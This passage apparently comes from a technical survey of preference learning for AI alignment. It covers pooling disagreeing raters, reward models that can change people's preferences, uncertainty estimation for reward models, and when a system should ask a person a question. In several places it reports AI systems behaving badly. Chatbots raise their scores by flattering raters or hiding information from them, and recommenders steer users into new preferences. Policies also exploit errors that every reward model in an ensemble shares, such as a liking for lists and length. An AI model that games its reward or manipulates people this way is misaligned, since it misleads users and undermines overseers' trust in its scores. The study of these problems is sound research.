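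He also offers two conjectures. The "totalitarian convergence conjecture" is that a powerful agent that is certain of an open-ended objective will try to disempower other agents in almost all cases. The "pluralistic non-convergence conjecture" is that a powerful agent with an uncertain objective will not try to do this unless the other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The first is plausible, since other agents may get in the way of nearly any fixed goal. The second looks doubtful for a system that maximises expected utility. Once it has nothing more to learn, such a system behaves as if it were certain of the probability-weighted average of its possible objectives. Before that, uncertainty about its goal gives it a reason to collect resources useful for many goals. The second conjecture may be more plausible for a system that leaves comparisons open and declines to act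 on them.

### Pooling raters who disagree

Companies that train reward models usually combine the comparisons of many raters without recording who made which. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the comparisons but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the rater's identity or the instructions she followed.

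In their example, a company trains a chatbot that advises school leavers in the United States on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families to pay for college. Suppose 80 per cent of raters lose 1 when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20 per cent gain 20. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 on average, but it loses four comparisons in five, so the reward model learns to leave it out. If the poorer students gained only 2, the average would be −0.4 and leaving it out would be right, yet the comparisons would be exactly the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons of this kind. (In their model, raters always pick what they prefer. If raters made Boltzmann errors, the frequency of those errors would say something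 about how much they cared.)

The reward model doesn't simply follow the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of options equally likely to come up, it ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. Here is a case with three answers:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of raters | 10 | 5 | 0 |
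| Utility for 40% of raters | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average utility | 6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |

P has the highest average utility and beats each of the others by 60 to 40. The reward model still ranks Q first, because everybody prefers Q to R. If the developers had left R out of the comparisons, P would have come first. So the ranking of two answers depends on which other answers the developers include, and they may not realise they are making this choice.

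Raters can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the larger group falsely claims to prefer R to Q, the shares become 60 per cent for P, 40 for Q and 50 for R, and the group gets its favourite. Benavoli and colleagues proved that honesty is a person's best policy when a machine serves only that person, but their proof doesn't extend to a machine that serves several people.

If the hidden differences affect all options alike, the reward model still ranks options correctly by average utility despite pooling. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this under mild conditions on the noise. They worry about options such as the Pell Grant message, on which raters differ far more than usual.

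Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives every answer a distribution of utilities instead of one number. One version learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer and predicts that $a$ beats $b$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right).$$

This resembles the Gaussian process model of comparisons, except that each answer has its own noise level. A large $\sigma$ indicates that hidden context matters for that answer. It represents aleatoric uncertainty rather than a lack of data.

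In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset in which raters had judged half of the answer pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They hid which half each pair came from. Then they gave the reward models pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful, and counted how often the harmful answer scored higher. For the last row of this table, they scored each answer by a value near the bottom of its distribution instead of by its mean.

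| Reward model | Trained on | Prefers the harmful answer | Identifies the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, scored pessimistically | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the distribution by itself made results slightly worse, and the gain came from using it pessimistically. A second version of the method showed the same pattern with a smaller improvement. The experiment is old and covers only how reward models rank ready-made answers, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. But it shows that a model can detect a conflict between two objectives that nobody had labelled.

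But pessimism doesn't always protect the minority. If leaving out the Pell Grant counts as 0 for everyone, the worst case of mentioning it is −1, and a pessimistic system leaves it out. If mentioning it counts as 0, the worst case of leaving it out is −20, and the system mentions it. Both descriptions fit the same preferences, so the system's choice depends on how people's utilities are put on a common scale, which their preferences don't determine. The formula also treats the utilities of two answers as independent, although the same rater judges both. It can show that P is controversial without showing that the people who dislike P are the ones who like R.

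### People whom the system can change

The robot that gave some probability to manipulated wants being real wants had a reason to manipulate people. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues (2024) study this problem in a model without uncertainty. A person in the model has a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can move her from one state to another.

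Their main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him certain content. Bob currently wants never to see that content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. If he became one, he would always want to see it, even if he were to stop being one. The best policy for the system according to Bob's current preferences is therefore the opposite of the best policy according to the preferences he would have as a conspiracy theorist.

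Suppose the system adds up his rewards as he experiences them:

$$U=\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

The first exposure scores −100, because the original Bob judges it. Each later one scores 100, because the new Bob judges it. If doing nothing scores 0, converting him gives a higher total by the third step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to this objective. They also prove, for a simple class of cases with two reward functions, that the best policy over a long enough period always changes the person if the changed person can be kept more satisfied on average.

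Replacing $\theta_t$ with the initial state $\theta_0$ stops the system from converting the original Bob. But it means that someone who starts as a conspiracy theorist stays one, even if he would have changed his mind. The system can also still influence people. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. A system that follows his initial wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even after he comes to hate it.

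Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system makes her easier to please |
| The person at the end | The system can manipulate her freely, since only the final verdict counts |
| The person at the start | It locks in her first views, or makes her miserable for their sake |
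| The person she would have become without the system | It can't help her to do better than that, and may still influence her |
| The person at each moment, with her development left as it would have been | Often it can only do nothing |
| The person at the next step only | It offers clickbait, which costs her trust later |
| One version of her that the designers consider correct | The designers must choose the version |
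| Every version, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often it can only do nothing |

They liken standard chatbot training to the second row, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore raise its score by flattering the rater or hiding information from her.

The examples are small, and they show that each objective can fail, not how often it does. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage without a theory to help friends whose wishes change. But the last row shows a drawback of safety, because the restriction that rightly rules out converting Bob would also rule out a course of therapy that the patient resents at first and later values.

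### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see such difficulties as a sign that alignment should not aim at preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that a utility function represents only the resulting preferences. It doesn't contain what "kind" or "fair" means to the person, and expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They would restrict reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other, but would have a general assistant follow standards appropriate to its role, negotiated by the people affected.

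One reply is that this criticism applies only to a single, known utility function, and that a system that keeps a distribution over utility functions, or a set of them, can represent everything the critics say is missing.

The reply can handle incompleteness if the system keeps a set of utilities, but not if it puts a probability distribution over them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list vectors and intervals of utilities among the ways to model incomplete preferences. A system that keeps both of the woman's utilities, and prefers one option to another only if it scores higher on both, will leave law and teaching unranked. If the system instead assigns each utility a probability of one half and averages them, law and teaching both score 6, and it picks the slightly better teaching job, which scores 6.05. It has then made a trade-off that she declined to make, because it treated her as unsure of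 what she wants when she is torn.

A distribution can record that people disagree, which is an improvement on pooling, but it can't determine what to do about the disagreement. In the Pell Grant example, averaging, counting wins and guarding against the worst case lead to different answers, and more data about the students won't show which rule is fair.

The reply is weakest for changing preferences. Carroll and colleagues give their system complete knowledge of every version of Bob and of how he moves between them, but the difficulty remains. Designers could still assign each version a probability of being the one that counts. With the rewards above and equal stakes on both sides, the system leaves Bob alone if the original version's probability is above one half. But designers can't infer that probability from Bob's behaviour. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can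 also describe a case in which the influence seems desirable, so the probability has to come from a judgement about what influence is legitimate.

Could a system treat the standards of a role as one more unknown utility function? Technically it could. It might score each action by how well a good assistant would be acting, keep several hypotheses about what that requires, and ask when they disagree. But the evidence would then include laws, agreements and people's reasons, besides their choices, and this gives up Russell's principle that the machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences. Suppose a user wants help with forging a reference. Her preference is strong and perfectly clear, so uncertainty about it gives the assistant no reason to refuse, whereas the standards of its role do. (An assistant that served everyone's preferences might refuse too, on behalf of the employer.)

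Under the proposal, the people negotiating these standards will also disagree about them, sometimes for the same reasons the raters disagreed. A standard such as "respect the user's wishes about her health" also doesn't determine what an assistant should do when a user who asked it last month to refuse all requests for fast food now wants a burger.

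## Measuring how unsure a learned reward model is

A reward model's predicted probability doesn't show the source of the model's uncertainty. A prediction of 50 per cent may mean that raters are evenly split or that the training data contained nothing like the two answers. More comparisons would reduce the uncertainty only in the second case.

High rewards also fail to show when the model is unsure. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gave 8 points to a short, useful answer and 20 to a long one full of bold type and buzzwords. The score of 20 did not indicate that the model had been trained on few such answers.

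### Splitting the uncertainty

Several reward models trained on the same comparisons can help to separate the two cases. They will tend to agree where the data are plentiful and may differ where the data leave room. To measure this, researchers often use entropy, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 0 for a certainty:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

If model $k$ of $K$ predicts $p_k$ and the average prediction is $\bar p$, then

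$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac1K\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric part is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew which model was right. The rest comes from disagreement between the models.

| Predictions of two models | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | From disagreement |
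|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

The 0.53 also measures how much we would learn from one rater's answer. If one of the two models must be right and we have no idea which, a single answer shifts the odds from even to 9 to 1. When both models predict 0.5, we learn nothing from the answer about which is right.

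The split between epistemic uncertainty and noise is only as good as the set of models, since two copies of the same model never disagree, however little data they learned from. An appendix to *RewardUQ* (2026) explains that the split also depends on where we assume the noise comes from. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, every answer has one fixed reward and all the randomness lies in the raters' choices, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Other models let the reward vary from one occasion to the next. A fixed reward gap of 1 predicts that 73 per cent of raters will prefer the better answer. A gap that averages 2 with a variance of 8 predicts almost exactly the same percentage, so we cannot learn which description is correct from any amount of data on that one pair.

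### Ensembles

The most common way to estimate uncertainty is with an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in something arbitrary, such as their random starting weights. The average of their rewards is the reward estimate, and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) also varied the training data by randomly giving each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 for each model, so each model learned from about half of the comparisons.

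Training five large models takes five times as much compute as training one, so developers look for parts the models can share. *RewardUQ* tested an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to one language model. It also tested 20 small networks, or "heads", that all read the output of the same frozen language model. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten heads on a shared model have only 20,480 trainable weights in total, and the ensemble takes about as much disk space as a single reward model. However, heads that read the same output can't disagree about anything the shared model has left out of it.

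The models in an ensemble can also give different rewards while making identical predictions. The Bradley–Terry rule uses only differences between rewards, so adding a constant to all of a model's rewards changes none of its predictions. Suppose one model gives two answers 3 and 2, and another gives them −1 and −2. Both predict that 73 per cent of raters will prefer the first answer, yet the standard deviation of their rewards is 2.8 for each answer, which could be mistaken for serious disagreement. *RewardUQ* avoids this by adding a penalty during training that pulls the rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero, and says developers often overlook this step. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* checked the gaps between the rewards for preferred and rejected answers directly and found that its ten heads still disagreed.

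### Dropout sampling

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each step of training, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Normally all the units are switched back on after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching some off, scores the same answer repeatedly and uses the spread of the scores as the uncertainty. This requires training only one model. *RewardUQ* applies dropout just before the last layer, so only that layer has to run 20 times.

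The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists several weaknesses of this method. The thinned-out networks closely resemble one another, and the method underestimates uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. The result is also sensitive to the share of units the designer switches off. Raising that share usually gives a wider spread from the same data.

### Laplace and last-layer methods

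Bayesian methods aim at a posterior over the network's weights. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the best-fitting weights, and makes it narrow in directions where a small change would make the fit much worse. This is too expensive for a whole language model, so most researchers apply it only to the last layer. They treat the reward as a weighted sum $\theta^\top z$ of the numbers $z$ with which the frozen model represents a prompt and its answer. The uncertainty about that reward is

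$$u(z)=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top.$$

Here $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ represent the preferred and the rejected answer in comparison $i$, $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior, and $w_i$ is larger for close calls. *RewardUQ* leaves out the $w_i$ to save computation. The formula then depends on which answers people compared but not on which they preferred, so it measures only how familiar an answer is.

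For example, suppose $z$ consists of two numbers, an answer's length and the amount of medical advice it contains. In all 99 comparisons, the answers differed by one unit of length and not at all in medical advice. With $\lambda=1$, $H$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A unit of length then contributes an uncertainty of 0.1, and a unit of medical advice contributes 1. Medical advice should contribute more because the comparisons provided no information about its effect.

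But if the frozen model doesn't represent medical advice at all, an answer full of it gets the same $z$ and the same low uncertainty as an ordinary answer of the same length. This is the main weakness of last-layer methods, which the survey describes as ignoring uncertainty about the features. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) partly fixes this by fitting the bell curve over LoRA adapters, which sit deeper in the network.

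### Networks that output their own spread

Another option is to train a single network to output both a mean and a variance for each answer, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did to detect hidden disagreement among raters. This adds little computation because the network needs only one more output. However, the variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, and for an unfamiliar answer it is as unreliable as the mean. Lou and colleagues therefore combined such networks into an ensemble, according to the summary in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026). Each network's variance then estimates the noise in the raters' judgments, while the differences between networks reflect uncertainty from lack of data.

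Pan and colleagues have their network output quantiles instead. Eleven quantiles divide the range of possible rewards into ten intervals, each of which should contain the true reward about 10 per cent of the time. They then correct the network's errors using conformal prediction. For each of, say, 99 held-out answers with known ratings, they count how many neighbouring intervals it takes to cover the rating, always using the shortest stretch for a given number of intervals. They then take the 90th smallest count. A new answer gets the shortest stretch of that many intervals, and the width of that stretch measures the uncertainty.

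The attraction is a proof that the stretch will contain the true rating at least 90 per cent of the time, even if the network is poor. But the guarantee is an average. It would hold if the method covered every rating on four-fifths of the answers and only half of them on the rest. (Pan and colleagues prove a guarantee for individual answers too, but it needs unlimited data and a network that learns the true distribution.)

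The proof also assumes that the new answer is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning roughly that it comes from the same source. Pan and colleagues draw their held-out answers from the data that the reward model learned from. During reinforcement learning, however, the answers come from the language model being trained (the policy), and its answers change as it learns. The guarantee therefore stops applying as the policy changes, which is when developers most need to know how far they can trust the reward.

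### Testing an estimate

The standard test is calibration on comparisons that the developers held back from training. If a reward model is 90 per cent confident on 100 pairs and picks the preferred answer in 75 of them, it is overconfident by 15 points. To get one number, testers sort predictions into bins and average the gaps, weighted by the number of pairs in each:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{observed share}_m-\text{mean prediction}_m\bigr|.$$

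This is the expected calibration error. Suppose the same model is 60 per cent confident on 300 other pairs and gets 180 of them right. Its calibration error is then only 3.75 points, even though its most confident predictions are wrong two and a half times as often as they should be. A model that always predicts 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated if testers count every pair in both orders, as *RewardUQ* does.

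A more serious limitation is that calibration doesn't measure the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Two models that predict 0.1 and 0.9 have the same average as two that both predict 0.5, so they get the same calibration score. Gleave and Irving needed data with known probabilities to test the split, so they trained one reward model on a large set of human comparisons of summaries and treated it as an oracle. They then trained an ensemble on labels sampled from the oracle's predictions and checked whether its members disagreed most where their average was furthest from the oracle's prediction.

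Disagreement between the models was only weakly related to their error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three models and 0.36 with 42, which even at the higher figure corresponds to only about 13 per cent of the variance. Yet the ensemble's average predictions of real human choices were well calibrated. An ensemble can therefore pass the usual calibration test even when its disagreement is a poor guide to where it is wrong. Gleave and Irving suspected that their models were too similar because all of them had started from one pretrained language model.

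Testers can also check whether uncertainty is higher on unfamiliar inputs. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses the standard deviation across reward models to detect unfamiliar answers and cites earlier work in which this worked well. But *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports a case in which disagreement rose as unfamiliarity fell. The experiment compared policies that differed in how strongly training had constrained them to stay near their starting point. Policies under stronger constraints gave answers closer to the reward model's training data, but the ensemble disagreed more about those answers. Both trends held without exception across the settings.

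This doesn't prove that the disagreement was wrong, since a reward model can also make mistakes on familiar-looking answers. The measure of familiarity was also crude. It was the distance to the average of the training data, and an answer can be close to that average without resembling any of the training examples. Still, a developer who took rising disagreement as a sign that the policy was producing unfamiliar answers would have been mistaken.

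### Errors that all the models share

Gleave and Irving's suspicion about pretraining led to a larger experiment. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed between versions. They fine-tuned each version five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. These models are much smaller than current ones, but few developers can afford to repeat pretraining just to study its effect.

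On held-out comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy in judging summaries was 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when picking the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining chose different ones more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining gave each other's top-ranked answers higher rewards than models with different pretraining did, so their agreement was partly due to shared errors.

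Ensembles still helped, and those with mixed pretraining helped more. A separate, larger reward model scored the chosen summaries higher than the starting policy's 85.3 per cent of the time when a single reward model chose them, 87.3 per cent when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90 per cent when the ensemble had mixed pretraining.

Even the mixed ensembles missed some errors, however. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50 per cent of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, and models trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. All the reward models in the ensemble rewarded these habits, so disagreement between them did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues think that ensembles estimate uncertainty well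 for close calls between familiar answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect dropout to have the same problem.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone can't reveal an error shared by every judge in an ensemble. Suppose all the judges overrate flattery by 2 points. They give exactly the scores they would give if flattery were worth 2 points more and they had judged it correctly. Telling these situations apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

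They also work out how disagreement relates to the error of the average. Suppose $J$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. Then

$$\text{error variance of the average}=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J},\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\sigma^2\,\frac{(J-1)(1-\rho)}{J}.$$

The two always add up to $\sigma^2$. For four judges with $\sigma^2=1$:

| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the average | Disagreement | Equivalent number of independent judges |
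|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

So if the judges are equally error-prone throughout, they disagree least when their average is least reliable. Disagreement can still be a useful warning if $\sigma^2$ varies a lot from answer to answer, since judges that make larger errors tend to differ more. If two judges give an answer different scores on a common scale, at least one must be wrong, but both may be wrong even if their scores match.

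Afrin and Shihab's audit of real reward models found that four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. If the judges' errors were equally large, this implies that the errors had a correlation of about 0.56. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

Evidence from outside an ensemble is hard to get. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges they had kept out of the ensembles. The judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the verdict depends on which outside judge is used. Even on the mathematics problems, which have known answers, 80 pairs of checked answers were far too few to put a useful bound on the ensemble's error. The allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical estimate was only 0.017. They calculate that a precise enough estimate would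 need about 100,000 pairs.

### Which method is best?

*RewardUQ* is the most thorough comparison of these methods for reward models. It covers four kinds of estimator: heads on a frozen model, LoRA ensembles, dropout and a Bayesian last layer. The estimators start from either the general-purpose Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The paper trains them on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tests them all on RewardBench, a separate collection that covers chat, safety and reasoning.

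To rank the methods, they count a prediction as confident if the reward intervals of the two answers don't overlap. They need this because wide intervals can easily pass a calibration test, and an interval that covers every possibility is never wrong. With $T$ correct and $F$ incorrect predictions, of which $C_T$ and $C_F$ are confident, the score is

$$\frac{C_T}{T+0.2F}-\frac{C_F}{F+0.2T}.$$

Suppose a model gets 80 pairs right and 20 wrong, and is confident about 40 of the correct predictions and 4 of the incorrect ones. Its score is 0.37. If it becomes confident about another 20 correct predictions and 10 incorrect ones, its score falls to 0.33.

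The starting model mattered more than the choice of estimator. The Bayesian last layer had the best score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads scored better on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. Both methods rely on a frozen model and did well with Skywork. With the general-purpose models, they did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which adjust the model. Larger models scored better, but the gains shrank as size increased, which the team attributes to overconfidence in the larger models. As models grew, their share of confident mistakes fell more slowly than their share of confident correct predictions rose.

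Calibration errors were mostly below 10 points for all four methods, but even a 10-point error can mean twice as many mistakes as a model's confidence implies, as when it is 90 per cent confident and right 80 per cent of the time. The errors were low partly because the team kept only settings whose calibration error was below 5 points on validation data, then ranked those by score. The comparison of confidence also depends on the interval widths the team chose. They used two standard deviations on either side for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian last layer.

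The advantage of the Bayesian last layer may not carry over to other tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compared a last-layer Laplace approximation with an ensemble of two models. The ensemble's uncertainty was a much better guide to how often the robots failed, and the ensemble took less time to train. Fitting the Laplace approximation took about five hours for each saved version of a 550-million-parameter network. However, this approximation was cruder than the one in *RewardUQ* because it ignored correlations between weights.

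### After the policy has moved

*RewardUQ* tests the methods under a mild distribution shift, because RewardBench differs from the training data. But RewardBench's answers are fixed, and none came from a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning to study the uncertainty estimates by themselves.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a shortage of data is only part of the problem. A reward model that can't fit every answer will fit the starting policy's most common answers at the expense of others, so collecting more comparisons of those answers won't produce the reward model that best fits the policy's answers after training. The paper proposes retraining the reward model repeatedly, giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the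 policy writes now. This improved results in summarisation and chat, but if the policy has changed a lot, few old comparisons will resemble its current answers.

Measurements on mathematics problems agree with this. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) studies a reward model that scores each step of a solution by the chance that the policy will go on to reach the right answer. Its errors were centred on zero for problems like those in its training data, but were substantially larger for a set of geometry problems it hadn't seen. The paper also points out an error that no estimator based on the original data can detect. The scores refer to the policy that the developers used to collect the data, so even a perfect score for that policy is wrong if a different policy, with a different chance of success, has to finish the solution.

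The best counterexample comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which trains a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, with a language model as the judge. The reward is the judge's probability that an answer is correct. All 25,600 answers in each run were also checked against an answer key that the judge never saw. The judge slightly underestimated the policy's accuracy throughout the 100 training steps, with an average reward 4 to 6 points below the true figure. A correct answer got a higher reward than an incorrect one 95.6 per cent of the time. The policy's answers got longer, but unlike the summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, the longer answers earned no extra reward.

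So calibration can persist when the policy changes. But the run was short, the policy was small, and the judge was assessing correctness, which has a definite answer. There are no reference answers for what people prefer, and the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found concerned matters of taste such as length and format. The evidence up to late 2026 gives no good reason to rely on any of these estimators for preferences after long training against the reward model.

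Eisenstein and colleagues hoped for methods that account for how far an answer is from the comparisons people have made. Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian process does this, since it is more uncertain about items unlike those in its data, and the 2026 survey lists a neural network method, SNGP, with the same property. Such methods still need a good measure of distance. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, answers were closest to the training data in the reward model's own representation where the ensemble disagreed most, so a method based on that distance would have been most confident there.

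## Deciding when to ask a person

A system should decide whether to ask a question based on how much better it can expect to choose once it has the answer. Even a reliable measure of uncertainty isn't enough, because a system can be very unsure about something that makes no difference to its choice, or only slightly unsure about something that could lead to disaster.

### What an answer is worth

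In the choice among options A, B and C, the system gives $u_1$ a probability of 0.8 and $u_2$ a probability of 0.2, so it picks B and expects 5.8. Suppose it can first ask the person a question that reveals which utility function is hers. If the answer is $u_1$, it picks A, worth 10. If the answer is $u_2$, it picks B, worth 5. On average it gets $0.8\times10+0.2\times5=9$, so a perfect answer is worth $9-5.8=3.2$. In general, the value of information from a question $q$ is

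$$VOI(q)=\sum_r P(r)\,\max_d EU(d\mid r)\;-\;\max_d EU(d),$$

where $r$ runs over the possible answers and $d$ over the decisions. (The off-switch game applies the same formula to the question "May I go ahead?")

*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes this increase in expected utility from a second measure, the most one should pay for the information. To decide whether to ask, a system has to compare the gain with the trouble of answering, and the lack of a common scale again makes this difficult. Doubling $u_1$ changes none of the person's choices, but it raises the value of a perfect answer from 3.2 to 5.

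People also make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer at rate $e$, a system that follows her answer expects $9-8.2e$.

| Wrong answers | Probability of $u_1$ after she says "$u_1$" | Expected utility | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 0.973 | 8.18 | 2.38 |
| 30% | 0.903 | 6.54 | 0.74 |
| 40% | 0.857 | 5.8 | 0 |

In the last row, her answer still changes the probability of $u_1$, from 0.8 to either 0.857 or 0.727. But A is better than B only if that probability is above 0.862. The system will pick B whatever she says, so it gains nothing by asking.

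A perfectly accurate answer can be useless for the same reason. Suppose that, given the system's information, C could be worth either 3 or −3 to the person. Her answer would remove a lot of uncertainty about her utilities, but B is better than C in both cases.

### Choosing the next question

Chajewska and colleagues used the value of information to shorten their interviews about prenatal testing. An interviewer normally takes one outcome at a time and varies the odds of a gamble until the patient is indifferent between the two. Their program instead asks whether she prefers the outcome to a gamble with particular odds, updates its probabilities, and often moves to a different outcome. It always asks the question with the highest value of information. It stops when the expected loss from recommending now, rather than after learning her utilities exactly, falls below a chosen threshold.

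There are infinitely many possible odds, but Chajewska and colleagues prove that the best question always lies at a point where two plans are equally good, so the program only has to check a limited number of these points.

In a test on the 51 women's recorded utilities, the program needed between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average with the looser of two thresholds, depending on the mother's age, although the model contained 108 outcomes. The average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter threshold, the program needed between 5.9 and 9.0 questions on average, and the average loss was at most 0.015. Some recommendations were much worse than average. The largest loss for one woman was 0.28 with the looser threshold and 0.087 with the stricter one.

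Because the program looks only one question ahead, it may stop asking too early. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with six outcomes arranged in a circle. The person values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05, but the system isn't told which two she likes. It can choose a gamble that yields either of two neighbours with equal probability, or a safe seventh outcome worth about 0.75.

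Suppose the system asks about outcome 2 and learns that she likes it. Her other favourite is then 1 or 3. A gamble on 1 and 2 is worth 0.95 if she likes both and 0.5 if she likes only one, so it averages 0.725. The safe outcome, worth 0.75, is still better. It is also better if she doesn't like outcome 2, so the first question has no value by itself. A system that looks only one question ahead will therefore ask nothing and choose the safe outcome. But two or three well-chosen questions are enough to identify the right pair. With Boutilier's deduction of 0.02 per question, the system ends up with at least 0.89 if she makes no mistakes.

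Boutilier treats the whole interview as one planning problem, a POMDP in which the hidden variable is the person's utility function. At each point the system can ask a question, which carries a penalty, or end the interview by making a decision. Planning for a problem with only four outcomes took more than three hours, but the program could then choose each question in hundredths of a second. The plans were only approximate, and the program frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Boutilier left a systematic count of the questions to a longer version of the paper.

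### Choosing comparisons for robots

Comparisons became popular in robotics because other kinds of feedback are hard to give. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions* that people find it difficult to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or the movement of an arm with many joints, or to rate one with a number. In their method, the robot generates two runs and asks which one the person prefers. Each answer counts against some of the possible reward functions, and the robot picks the comparison that should remove as much of the remaining set as possible.

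Sadigh and colleagues prove a limit on the number of questions their method needs. In a driving task, it found the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively or couldn't generate new driving runs. They also tested it with real people. The results don't establish what percentage of questions the method saves in general.

The questions that remove the most hypotheses, a criterion called volume removal, can be hard for people to answer. When all the remaining hypotheses rate two runs about equally, a person will struggle to choose between the runs, and her answer will teach the system little. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), choosing questions by expected information gain tends to favour easier ones than volume removal does. The survey also lists two other criteria: the variety of the questions and the time needed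 to generate each one, since people don't like to wait.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested whether a reward model needs fewer comparisons if the developers choose more carefully which answers to compare. For every prompt, a small language model wrote 100 answers, and each method picked two:

- The passive method picks two at random, as developers normally do.
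- Boltzmann exploration favours answers with a high predicted reward and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax picks the pair on whose comparison the ten reward models in an ensemble disagree most.
- Double Thompson sampling picks one reward model at random and takes its favourite answer, then does the same again until it has a different answer.

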